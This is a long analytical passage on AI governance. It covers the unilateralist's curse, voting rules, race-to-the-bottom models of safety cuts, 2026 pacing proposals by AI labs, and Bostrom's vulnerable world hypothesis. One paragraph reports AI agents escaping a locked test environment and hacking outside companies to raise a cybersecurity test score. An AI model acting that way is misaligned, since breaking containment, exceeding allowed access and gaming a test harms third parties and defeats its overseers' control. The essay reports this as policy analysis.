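A majority vote beats a single decider on both counts. The curse is therefore a reason not to let many agents act alone, but not a reason to hand the decision to one of them. A single AI project whose chief executive decides alone will make about five times as many mistakes of this kind as five developers who bind themselves to a majority vote. The project could match them by giving the decision to a board of five independent members. The curse depends on how many people can act without anyone else's agreement, which may be quite different from the number of organizations building AI.

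A vote cancels only the errors that differ from person to person. If all five agents also overestimate the initiative's value by 1, a majority approves the bad initiative 50% of the time, as often as a single decider would. If each agent is free to act alone, at least one goes ahead 97% of the time. Five executives who share an industry's enthusiasm could well make the same kind of error.

The last row of the table shows the curse in reverse. When every agent has to agree, the most pessimistic one decides, and the group wrongly abandons a good initiative 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. They note that some vetoes reflect national interest, but others may reflect honest disagreement about what is good for the world. A treaty that takes effect only when every signatory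 ratifies it has the same weakness. People who want an international agreement on AI safety should therefore worry about unanimity rules for the same reason they worry about lone developers.

### What higher stakes change

Higher stakes make it more important to have a good decision rule, but they don't change which rule is good. Suppose someone comes to believe that AI's effects will be ten times larger than she had thought. The initiative's value goes from −1 to −10, and the typical error in estimating it goes from 1 to 10. The chance of a mistake depends only on the ratio between the two, so it stays at 16% for one agent, 58% for at least one of five, and 3% for a majority of five. The expected loss, however, rises from 0.58 to 5.8 if any agent can act alone, and from 0.03 to 0.3 if the five vote.

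The probabilities do change if the stakes and the errors grow at different rates. If the errors triple while V stays at −1, the three figures become 37%, 90% and 27%. If V falls to −3 while the errors keep a standard deviation of 1, a single agent errs about 0.1% of the time, and the chance that at least one of five errs is less than 1%. The curse is worst when an initiative is moderately bad and hard to judge. A few independent agents will nearly always leave an obviously terrible initiative alone, but with a thousand agents there is still a 74% chance that at least one goes ahead.

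The severity of the curse therefore depends heavily on why someone expects extreme outcomes. If she thinks AI would be disastrous in ways that any competent developer could see, she has little to fear from the curse while there are few developers. If she thinks the outcome will be either wonderful or terrible and that nobody has good evidence about which, the errors are large relative to the stakes and the curse is severe. Voting also works less well in that case, since a majority of five is still wrong 27% of the time.

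### How many approvals to require

Decision rules range from letting anyone act to letting anyone block. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), the economists Sah and Stiglitz studied organizations whose members share a goal but judge projects imperfectly. In what they call a polyarchy, a project goes ahead as soon as any one member approves it. In a hierarchy, it needs approval at every level. They treat polyarchies as decentralized and hierarchies as centralized. Polyarchies accept too many bad projects, and hierarchies reject too many good ones. A committee can set the number of approvals it requires anywhere from one member to all of them.

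The best number depends on the quality of the projects on offer. If a fraction α of projects are good, Sah and Stiglitz summarize that quality as

β = (1 − α) × (loss from a bad project) / (α × (gain from a good one)).

When β is 1, accepting every project without looking at it would break even on average. In that case, if members are as likely to approve a bad project as to reject a good one, a simple majority is the best rule. When β is higher, the best rule requires more approvals.

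If five members are each right 84% of the time, as in the table, the committee should require three approvals until β reaches 5.3, four above that, and all five above 149. Once β passes about 4,200, the committee should reject everything, because even unanimous approval is too weak as evidence. A single decider who is equally accurate should stop approving anything at 5.3. A group that pools several judgments can therefore justify risks that a single person couldn't.

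All the forecasts at the start of this report averaged 0, so all of them have a β of 1, including the one with a 90% chance of +2 and a 10% chance of −18. A simple majority remains the best rule for them, however spread out the outcomes are. But if the person who made that last forecast thinks extinction is a hundred times worse than −18, β becomes 100 and she should want four approvals out of five. Believing that the expected losses exceed the expected gains is therefore a reason to require more people's consent, which is compatible with any number of builders.

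Sah and Stiglitz also found that a larger committee should require more approvals, though the number should grow by less than one for each new member. If both kinds of error are equally likely, it should grow by about one for every two new members, so a committee that expands from five members to seven would go from three approvals to four. But when AI developers act independently, one approval is enough, however many developers there are.

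Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy rejects bad projects because several people in turn can each say no. A single AI project in which everyone defers to one leader has no such protection, so this result doesn't support a single project just because Sah and Stiglitz describe hierarchies as centralized. An earlier paper, *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986), found that when the people in charge also choose who will be in charge next, the quality of managers varies more over time in a more centralized system. A lone decider's error rate may be lower than the 16% in the table or much higher, and a centralized system is more exposed to that difference.

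### Remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which someone who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by enough to remove the group's bias toward acting. They consider several ways to apply it.

The most direct remedy is to share information. If five agents average their estimates and act on the result, the chance of wrongly going ahead falls to about 1%, slightly lower than with a vote. But sharing takes time, and the agents may not know who else could act. Sometimes the information itself is dangerous, as when scientists disagree about publishing a method for making a virus more contagious. People can also know the same facts and still disagree.

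Agents who can't communicate can each adopt a stricter standard for acting. The reasoning comes from auctions, where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. A sensible bidder therefore bids less, based on what the item is probably worth if her estimate is the highest. Similarly, an agent's decision to publish makes a difference only if nobody else would publish, and in that case everyone else has seen reasons not to. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold when both the true values and the errors are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With two agents, each should act only if her estimate is above 0.54. With four, the threshold is 1. When V is −1, that threshold cuts the chance that one of the four wrongly acts from 50% to 9%, while the chance that somebody undertakes an initiative worth +1 falls only from 99.9%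 to 94%.

Agents can also keep their own opinions but let the group decide what to do, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even with an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest agent act, the group does as well as a single decider. A majority vote does better, and agents who can't organize one can follow the result they would expect. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its dangers together. The pause held until the following February, when they met at Asilomar and agreed on guidelines.

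Laws can do the same job within a country. But deferring to national law recreates the problem between countries, because the country with the most favorable view of an initiative will be the first to allow it. When the US government took over decisions about access to frontier models in 2026, it reduced the number of American organizations that could decide alone but did nothing about decisions made in China or Europe.

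The result of a vote also depends on who may vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people are unable to act only because they decided long ago that acting would be wrong, and so never developed the means. Limiting the vote to those able to act therefore biases it toward optimists. A vote among frontier developers would have this bias because it would exclude everyone who considered building AGI and decided against it. Including the public would correct the bias but add voters who know less about the systems. If a developer intends to go ahead whatever the result, the others seem to have little reason to count its vote.

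### Do people adjust on their own?

An agent who reasons like the sensible bidder doesn't need a norm to restrain her. On this view, the curse only affects people who act on their first impressions, so it should be less of a worry if AI developers are more rational.

Rational caution makes up for only part of what agents lose by deciding separately, though. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), describes agents who each see a green or a red light, where green correctly signals a good initiative 75% of the time. If everyone who sees green acts, the group acts too often. If nobody ever acts, the others learn nothing from one agent's restraint, and each would do better to follow her own light. The best they can do without talking or assigning roles is to act on a green light only some of the time. For five agents, when good and bad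 initiatives are equally common, the best frequency is 43%. The group then chooses correctly 71% of the time, compared with 62% if everyone acts on green. A single agent who follows her own light would be right 75% of the time, and a majority vote would be right 90% of the time.

Real people are also not perfectly rational. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) compares theoretical predictions with the bids that Holt and Sherman recorded in 1994 laboratory experiments. In the version where careless reasoning leads people to overpay, bids averaged 3.78, while a fully rational bidder would have offered about 3.00. In the version where it leads them to offer too little, bids averaged 0.74 instead of about 1.00. When the setup encouraged neither error, bids averaged 2.03, almost exactly the rational 2.00. People could evidently do the basic calculation but went wrong when they had to work out what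 a successful bid would imply.

Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *It Only Takes One*, tested the unilateralist's curse in eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with another 847. They gave scenarios to elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges, and had members of the public play games for money. Participants always shared a goal but had different information about whether a risky action would serve it, and any one of them could impose it on everyone.

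People often imposed the action when their own information made it look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. But they also did not want to be solely responsible for a bad result, so they sometimes held back from an action that looked worthwhile. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people imposed too often. The reluctance to take responsibility had a substantial effect when only a few people could impose the action and they knew the stakes were high.

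One experimental game illustrates how large the gap can be. A prize is in box A or box B, with equal probability. Each player gets a private clue and learns how reliable it is, from 51% to 100%. The group opens A unless at least one player insists on B. Baldava, in *Unilateralist*, rebuilt this game as a computer simulation and fitted simple formulas to the experimental data. In these formulas, a player in a group of three insists on B when her clue is at least 76% reliable if the prize is one cent, and 80% if it is a dollar. The ideal threshold for three players is about 75%, so these groups were careful enough, and slightly too careful when playing for a dollar. In a group of forty, the ideal threshold rises to 96%, but the fitted thresholds rise only to 77% and 81%.

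If all forty players use a threshold of 77%, somebody wrongly insists on B in about nine out of ten rounds where the prize is in A. With the ideal threshold, this happens in about one out of twenty, and the group still opens B in roughly 95% of the rounds where it should. In Baldava's formulas, people respond a little to the stakes and hardly at all to the number of others who could act. The formulas are approximations, so they are better evidence for this pattern than for the exact percentages.

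A few frontier developers who know that their decisions could be catastrophic are in the situation where Lewis and colleagues found the most restraint. Thousands of organizations that can each modify a powerful model are closer to the group of forty. However, a game for a dollar is very different from a decision about AGI, and a company may spread responsibility among so many people that nobody feels solely responsible.

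### Mavericks, whistleblowers and cartels

History offers many examples of people who were right to ignore the majority. Bostrom and colleagues grant that universal conformity might well have done more harm than good in the past. In the 2013 version, they call it embarrassing for their argument that their principle seems to imply Galileo should have obeyed the Church. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* adds Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands. It argues that loyalty, fear of punishment and the difficulty of improving anything already hold people back, so a general rule against acting alone would slow progress everywhere. It proposes that people who oppose an action argue instead about the specific harm it might do.

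Some of these cases fall outside the model, in which people share a goal and differ only in their estimates of how to reach it. Tubman and the slaveholders didn't share a goal, and a commenter on the essay makes a similar point about Galileo and the Church. The essay's heroes also include Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged in 1983 that a warning of incoming American missiles was false. Petrov prevented an irreversible action, so his case supports requiring several people to agree before such an action is taken.

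The rest of the objection has some force. Suppose everyone in the model is too timid and underestimates every initiative by 1. A majority of five then approves a good initiative (V = +1) only 50% of the time. If any of the five can act alone, it goes ahead 97% of the time, and a bad one (V = −1) goes ahead only 11% of the time. Letting each person act alone is clearly the better rule for people this timid. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the curse may have helped in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority, but they suspect that scientists are now much less deferential because originality wins them prizes. That seems even more likely for AI developers, who compete to be first.

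Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that humanity may have been lucky. Luck could explain the good results of thousands of separate gambles on new ideas if those results were all connected, because the gambles would then amount to one large bet on science that happened to turn out well. Some of the essay's commenters add that newer technologies are more likely to have global, irreversible effects, so a good record is weak evidence about the next case. One of them recommends "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which would keep the independent thinking that mavericks provide.

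Whistleblowing is harder to reconcile with the principle. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US government history of the Vietnam War, and most of the officials who could have done the same would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the imaginary vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have wanted the papers published. Including outsiders can justify the leak, but it weakens the principle, because anyone who wants to act can look for a group that would agree with her.

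The 2013 version raises a related worry about cartels. Mafia bosses who each defer to the majority will cooperate better, which makes everyone else less safe. If the leading AI developers agreed to act only with one another's consent, they could use that agreement to block a reckless release or to protect their own position. The principle works best for groups whose members want the common good, and outsiders can't always tell whether they do.

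Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks society already manages the problem in most areas. A chemist who finds a promising molecule with possible side effects should pass it on, because many later stages of testing exist to catch the dangers. Most new businesses fail, but the public is better off because people keep starting them. Armstrong expects the curse to matter where there is a small chance of an enormous disaster, where regulation is weak, and where the technology is too new to have safeguards. He thought future AI, though not the AI of 2016, would meet all three conditions. If he is right, building reliable safeguards for AI would also weaken the case for restricting who may act.

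### Releasing model weights

Publishing a model's weights seems to be a clear example of the unilateralist's curse, because any developer with a capable model can do it without asking the others. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes such a release as irreversible, since the developer can't control the copies. A developer that withholds its weights can reconsider at any time. If five developers reconsidered a bad release every year and made independent errors each time, the chance that at least one of them had gone ahead would rise from 58% after one year to 93% after three.

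Several of the model's assumptions don't hold here. Developers read the same research and use similar safety tests, so their errors are probably correlated. If the correlation between each pair is 0.75, the chance that at least one of five developers acts wrongly falls from 58% to about a third. But correlated errors also remove much of the benefit of deciding by vote.

The model of the curse also assumes that an initiative has the same value whoever undertakes it. But AI models differ in capability, and the effect of releasing one depends on what people can already get. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, argues that withholding a model delays only people who can't get something comparable elsewhere. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. The company had found that it scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of its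 best closed models on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, open-weight models that the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had already released performed about as well. On that measure, OpenAI's decision could have made little difference either way. The curse applies mainly to whoever first releases a new level of capability, and later developers can truthfully say that they are adding little.

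Developers also don't decide purely for the common good. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes strategic motives for open release alongside a belief in open science. A developer may also hurry because it fears its rivals. Self-interest can make harmful releases more common than the model predicts, but it can also make them less common, since a company that earns its money by selling access has a reason to keep its weights secret.

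The number of people able to act is uncertain too. Until the late 1970s, only four governments were thought to know how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had kept it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy was fueling the Cold War. For AI, the count should include any employee who could copy the weights and anyone who could steal them. A single project with two hundred such employees may be more exposed to a unilateral release than five companies that each give three people access to the weights.

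OpenAI postponed gpt-oss over safety concerns before releasing it, much as an agent with a stricter threshold would. *Beyond the Binary* welcomes the delay as a precedent, but warns that separate assessments by each developer can't protect the whole system when several of them are reaching similar capabilities. Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone adopts the stricter thresholds they calculate. If four developers raise their standards and a fifth doesn't, the chance of a harmful release can't fall below the fifth developer's error rate, which is 16% in the original example.

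## Competition between developers and the pressure to cut safety

In the model of the unilateralist's curse, everyone wants the same thing, and the harm comes from honest mistakes. Rival AI developers also want to be first, so a developer may know exactly how dangerous a shortcut is and still take it, for fear that a competitor will take it sooner.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the pressure to cut safety as a game in which several teams race to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team's ability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ. Each team also chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The outcome then depends only on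 the winner's safety level. With probability s the winner's AI works as intended, and otherwise it causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for hostility. If e is 0, the teams don't care who wins. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams are fully hostile (e = 1), µ is 1, and neither team knows its own ability or the other's. Armstrong and colleagues think real developers are close to this state of ignorance, since they know their resources but not how hard the problem is. If both teams take every precaution, each has a 50% chance of success and nobody causes a disaster. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of finishing first rises to about 60%. Its AI works nine times out of ten, so its overall chance of success rises from 50% to 54%.

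The other team can do the same calculation, so the cuts continue until both are at 0.5. They stop there because a team that cut further, to 0.4, would win the race 60% of the time but succeed only 24% of the time, down from 25%. The risk of disaster has risen from zero to 50%, and each team has halved its own chance of success without gaining on the other. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied that term to the leading AI companies.

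For n teams, the calculation goes as follows. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s·e to the team, so the cut gains it ε·s·e/µ. But the team has a 1/n chance of being the winner, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε, so the cost is ε/n. The teams stop cutting when gain and cost are equal, which happens at

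s = µ / (e·n),

or at full safety if this comes out above 1.

In the model, the number of teams and their hostility, e, affect the risk only through their product. Halving the hostility therefore helps as much as halving the number of teams, and five teams with e at 0.4 run the same 50% risk as two teams with e at 1. The model supports merging projects, but it gives equal support to anything that makes rivals mind losing less. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging in most situations, and they also suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims.

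The formula changes if teams know more. The table gives the risk of disaster when µ is 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own ability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's ability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In every column of the table, teams are safest when they know no one's ability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks. If everyone's ability is public, the leader can take precautions when it is far ahead but has to cut them when the runner-up is close. Whether public knowledge is more dangerous than teams knowing only their own ability depends on µ and on the hostility between teams, e. At e = 0.5, the teams in the table are safer when they know every team's ability than when they know only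 their own.

Adding teams can reduce the risk, but only in a narrow case. If ability matters much more than shortcuts (µ = 5), hostility is 0.5 and each team knows only its own ability, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. The risk falls because only weak teams take shortcuts in this case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

### Changing the model's assumptions

A team without rivals has no reason to cut safety, and this model assumes that full safety eliminates all risk, so a single project is always safe in the model. This leaves out the possibility that nobody knows how to make the AI safe. If even the most careful team had a 20% chance of disaster, the risk would be 20% with a single team and 60% with the two hostile teams. Merging the teams would still reduce the risk, but not to an acceptable level.

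The model's teams also know how careful their rivals are. Real teams have to guess, and a wrong guess can start a race even between teams that don't care who wins. Suppose two such teams (e = 0) are each wrongly convinced that the other will take only half the possible precautions. Each then wants to win to keep a careless team from winning. With µ = 1, each team's best choice given that belief is to cut its safety from 1 to 0.83. The actual risk of disaster is then 17%, although both teams wanted only to avoid one.

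A rival also complicates Jones's choice between building and stopping. His more cautious society accepts at most a 4.9% risk of extinction, so it should reject an AI that carries an 8% risk. But if a second country will build the same AI anyway, and whichever finishes first determines everyone's fate, rejecting the AI doesn't avoid the risk, and both countries build an AI that each would have rejected without a rival.

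The result is different if each country's AI carries its own separate 8% risk. The first AI then does not justify building the second, because the second would still expose anyone who survived the first to more danger than they should accept. "They will do it anyway" is a good argument for a second project only to the extent that the project adds no danger of its own.

### What extreme stakes do to the incentives

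Making everything in the race model ten times more important changes nothing, because hostility is a ratio. Write W for the value to a team of its own success, R for the value of a rival's success and D for the value of a disaster. Then

e = (W − R) / (W − D),

or what the team loses if a rival wins, as a fraction of what it loses in a disaster.

In the model, a larger prize for the winner raises the risk of disaster, while a worse disaster lowers it. In one example, five teams know nobody's ability, µ is 1, and the payoffs are 100 for the winner (W), 50 for the losers (R) and 0 for a disaster (D). Hostility is then 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 60%. Raising W to 1,000 increases hostility to 0.95 and the risk to 79%. If W stays at 100 and D falls to −100 instead, the risk drops to 20%, and at −150 every team takes full precautions. With W at 1,000 and D at −1,000, the risk is 58%, close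 to the original 60%. Someone who expects AI to turn out either wonderfully or terribly therefore can't tell from that belief alone whether developers will race harder.

A developer's incentive to prevent a disaster depends on the loss it expects to bear, which is only part of the total. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested. An executive who dies in an extinction loses one life, and may or may not give much weight to the other eight billion. After an AI-assisted attack that kills a million people somewhere else, the company that made the model may face lawsuits and lose customers. So extinction deters a self-interested developer more than a smaller catastrophe that it expects to survive, provided it believes extinction is a real possibility.

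Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that racing forward "at all costs seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In the model's terms, he apparently puts a very low value on D, a disaster. But others may put an equally low value on R, a rival's victory. A developer who thinks a rival would use AI to impose a permanent dictatorship sees little difference between losing the race and a disaster, which brings e close to 1. Fear of power concentration can therefore intensify a race that fear of extinction would slow, even when both fears are justified.

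### How competition can raise safety

The race model treats precautions only as a disadvantage to the developer that takes them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that they can also bring a company advantages and that rivals will then copy the precautions, which he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when people accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he tells them to mention it to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do so, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

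This is an executive's account of his own strategy, and it includes no figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but notes that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever it is known for, so rivals may get a false idea of what recruits care about. His more serious objection is that Anthropic draws its competitors into two races at once, one toward better practices and one toward superintelligence. For someone who thinks even the best current practices are far from adequate, the improvement in practices does not justify the faster race to superintelligence. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards but that its lead also speeds up the whole field.

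Customers can reward developers only for safety they can observe. They will notice if a model deletes their files or leaks their data, and a company that prevents this may win business from one that doesn't. They find it much harder to judge whether a developer's internal models are under control, and a catastrophe would harm people who never bought the developer's products.

Published safety research avoids this weakness because it reduces how much precautions slow every team down. A published technique that halves the slowdown from full safety is equivalent to doubling µ. If the teams are fully hostile and don't know anyone's ability, including their own, the risk then falls from 80% to 60% with five teams, and from 50% to zero with two. The teams don't need to merge for this, but a team that finds such a technique has to give it away.

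Rivals also put pressure on one another to disclose information. In November 2026 Pachocki published the trend in OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later training that turns it into an assistant. In a comment reproduced in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI and said it had shared more than Anthropic. On December 4 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's curve, "responding in kind". Kaplan notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that labs rarely share such data.

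In the race model, two hostile teams that learn each other's ability go from a 50% risk to 67%, which is a reason to be uneasy about this exchange. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but he judged that shared safety measures were urgent enough to outweigh the concern. Showing sensitive figures to outside inspectors instead of rivals may keep most of the benefit without the drawback. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes public figures on how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. It also describes a plan to give independent evaluators access to internal data so that they can check such figures.

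### Slowing down without merging

Developers in a prisoner's dilemma can try to agree on a slower pace while remaining separate companies. Several such proposals appeared in 2026. Scientific American reported that in June Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, which it said would hold only if the leading labs took part and could credibly show that they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he didn't believe the call was genuine and thought Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted to keep going at full speed.

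On July 21 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the company paused its training in response, and he later said developers "may have to pace the rate of AI development", Axios reported.

A week later, employees of frontier developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and 1,324 by early August (Willison, 2026). Amodei and Pachocki signed it. The signatories ask the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026),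 but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet.

Enforcement would be up to governments. The signatories are individuals, so the statement binds no company, and it relies on an international effort to bring in developers whose staff didn't sign. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the objections that followed within two days: the companies wanted rules that would protect them from competitors, they were naive about China, and they were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. The race model partly answers the last objection, because a company that stops alone loses the race to the others. OpenAI says that a second pause, in September, put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

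Then on November 30 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman say they want labs to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a lab would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI still favors competition, which it says drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. The plan is meant to let several companies keep competing under the same limits.

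OpenAI suggests perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss, as the yardstick. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. A cap on perplexity would leave a large gap because perplexity doesn't measure the skills models gain from later reinforcement learning, such as writing code and solving scientific problems. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that open-weight models with the same perplexity have gained capability 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall. If closed models behave similarly, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

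Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the statement doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that labs comply, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. The statement calls rejecting superintelligence that would cost humanity its control a commitment "every frontier lab should be willing to make", but it has no provision for a lab that isn't willing.

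Amodei's plan relies on federal law, which would bind American developers whether or not they agreed with it. In his essay, he asks Congress to require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators who work inside the companies with employee-like access. He also asks for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (AI systems building more capable successors without human involvement) and a way to control the pace of frontier development as a whole. For China, he relies on diplomacy and export controls. He rejects a complete stop partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

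Without waiting for Congress, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. According to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose about half of it with a delay that long.

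Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve future models. Amodei, its chief executive, had recommended 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to the pressure to satisfy investors and keep up in the race. This is a direct illustration of the race model, because Anthropic has committed to a shorter wait on its own than Amodei thinks all developers should adopt together.

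The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes that six more generations of models might follow once self-improvement takes off. Waiting 14 days for each would add 12 weeks in total, compared with roughly 12 to 18 months under the longer periods. These figures are upper limits, since researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait.

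None of these plans can count on everyone joining, but an incomplete agreement may still help. In the earlier example of five fully hostile teams that know nobody's ability, the risk of disaster is 80% when all of them race. If four commit to full safety and the fifth acts in its own interest, the fifth will choose a safety level of about 0.6. It will then win the race 60% of the time, and the risk of disaster will fall to 24%. Each of the four that keep their word will also have a 10% chance of succeeding, up from 4% when all five race.

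The agreement is fragile, however. Any of the four teams could raise its chance of success from 10% to about 25% by copying the fifth, so each has a strong reason to leave unless someone can detect and punish leaving. The agreement also raises the most reckless team's chance of building the decisive AI from 20% to 60%. Someone who mainly fears disaster should still welcome the agreement, but someone who mainly fears what that team would do with its victory might prefer to keep racing.

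Even an agreement that everyone keeps may benefit the companies that write it. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that the calls for pacing may be sincere but argues that extra time would also help the leading labs strategically. That makes their support easier to believe, because pacing is in their interest. It also gives smaller developers a reason to ask who sets the limits, and whether a rule that slows everyone equally would preserve the leaders' position.

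## The spread of dangerous capabilities

A pacing agreement limits how quickly developers build frontier models, but not who uses a finished model or for what. If a model could help one person kill millions, each additional user would be a possible attacker. Bostrom made the best-known argument that such dangers require strong central control, and his argument applies to technology in general.

### The urn of inventions

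Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, gray balls are mixed or moderately harmful ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back. Humanity has never drawn a black ball, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

Nuclear weapons illustrate the luck Bostrom has in mind. A bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had instead found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Secrecy would fail because other scientists would rediscover the method, and no government could collect all the glass, metal and batteries. Only a tiny fraction of people would want to destroy a city,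 but they could destroy many cities.

According to the vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing terrible crimes, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them. Devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. This can be far less severe than extinction, so someone can accept the hypothesis without holding the extreme-outcome belief.

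Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable.

| Vulnerability | How the devastation happens | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| Type 2a | A few powerful actors have a strong incentive to use a destructive technology | A nuclear first strike that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate |
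| Type 2b | Many people each gain from doing slight damage, and the damage adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
| Type 0 | People go ahead in good faith with a technology whose danger nobody has noticed | A physics experiment that turns the planet into strange matter |

Having fewer controllers directly reduces the danger from individuals. It does much less to reduce the temptation to strike first, which can arise between just two rivals. Bostrom puts a race to build superintelligence in the same category. Even a single careful project can cause a disaster if nobody has noticed the danger.

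The danger from individuals depends heavily on how many people have access to a dangerous technology. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment. Suppose the figure is one in a million, and that these people are as likely as anyone else to get access. If 10,000 people have access, there is a 1% chance that the group includes at least one of them. With a million people the chance is 63%, and with 100 million the group would include about a hundred of them.

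Bostrom also estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers would cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization. If the number needed is between one and 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely, halving the number of attackers lowers the risk by about 7.5 percentage points (log₁₀ 2 divided by 4). Halving the number of people with access has the same effect, but cutting it a thousandfold can lower the risk by 75 points. Replacing a public download with a small group of vetted users therefore lowers the risk far more than reducing five such groups to one, which lowers it by at most 17 points.

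### Why Bostrom turns to global governance

Bostrom considers several ways to protect a vulnerable world. He argues that stopping all technological development would itself be a catastrophe, though he favors slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. Changing people's motives would hardly help if one remaining attacker could still cause disaster. That leaves policing good enough to stop almost every attack in advance, and global governance strong enough to make states cooperate.

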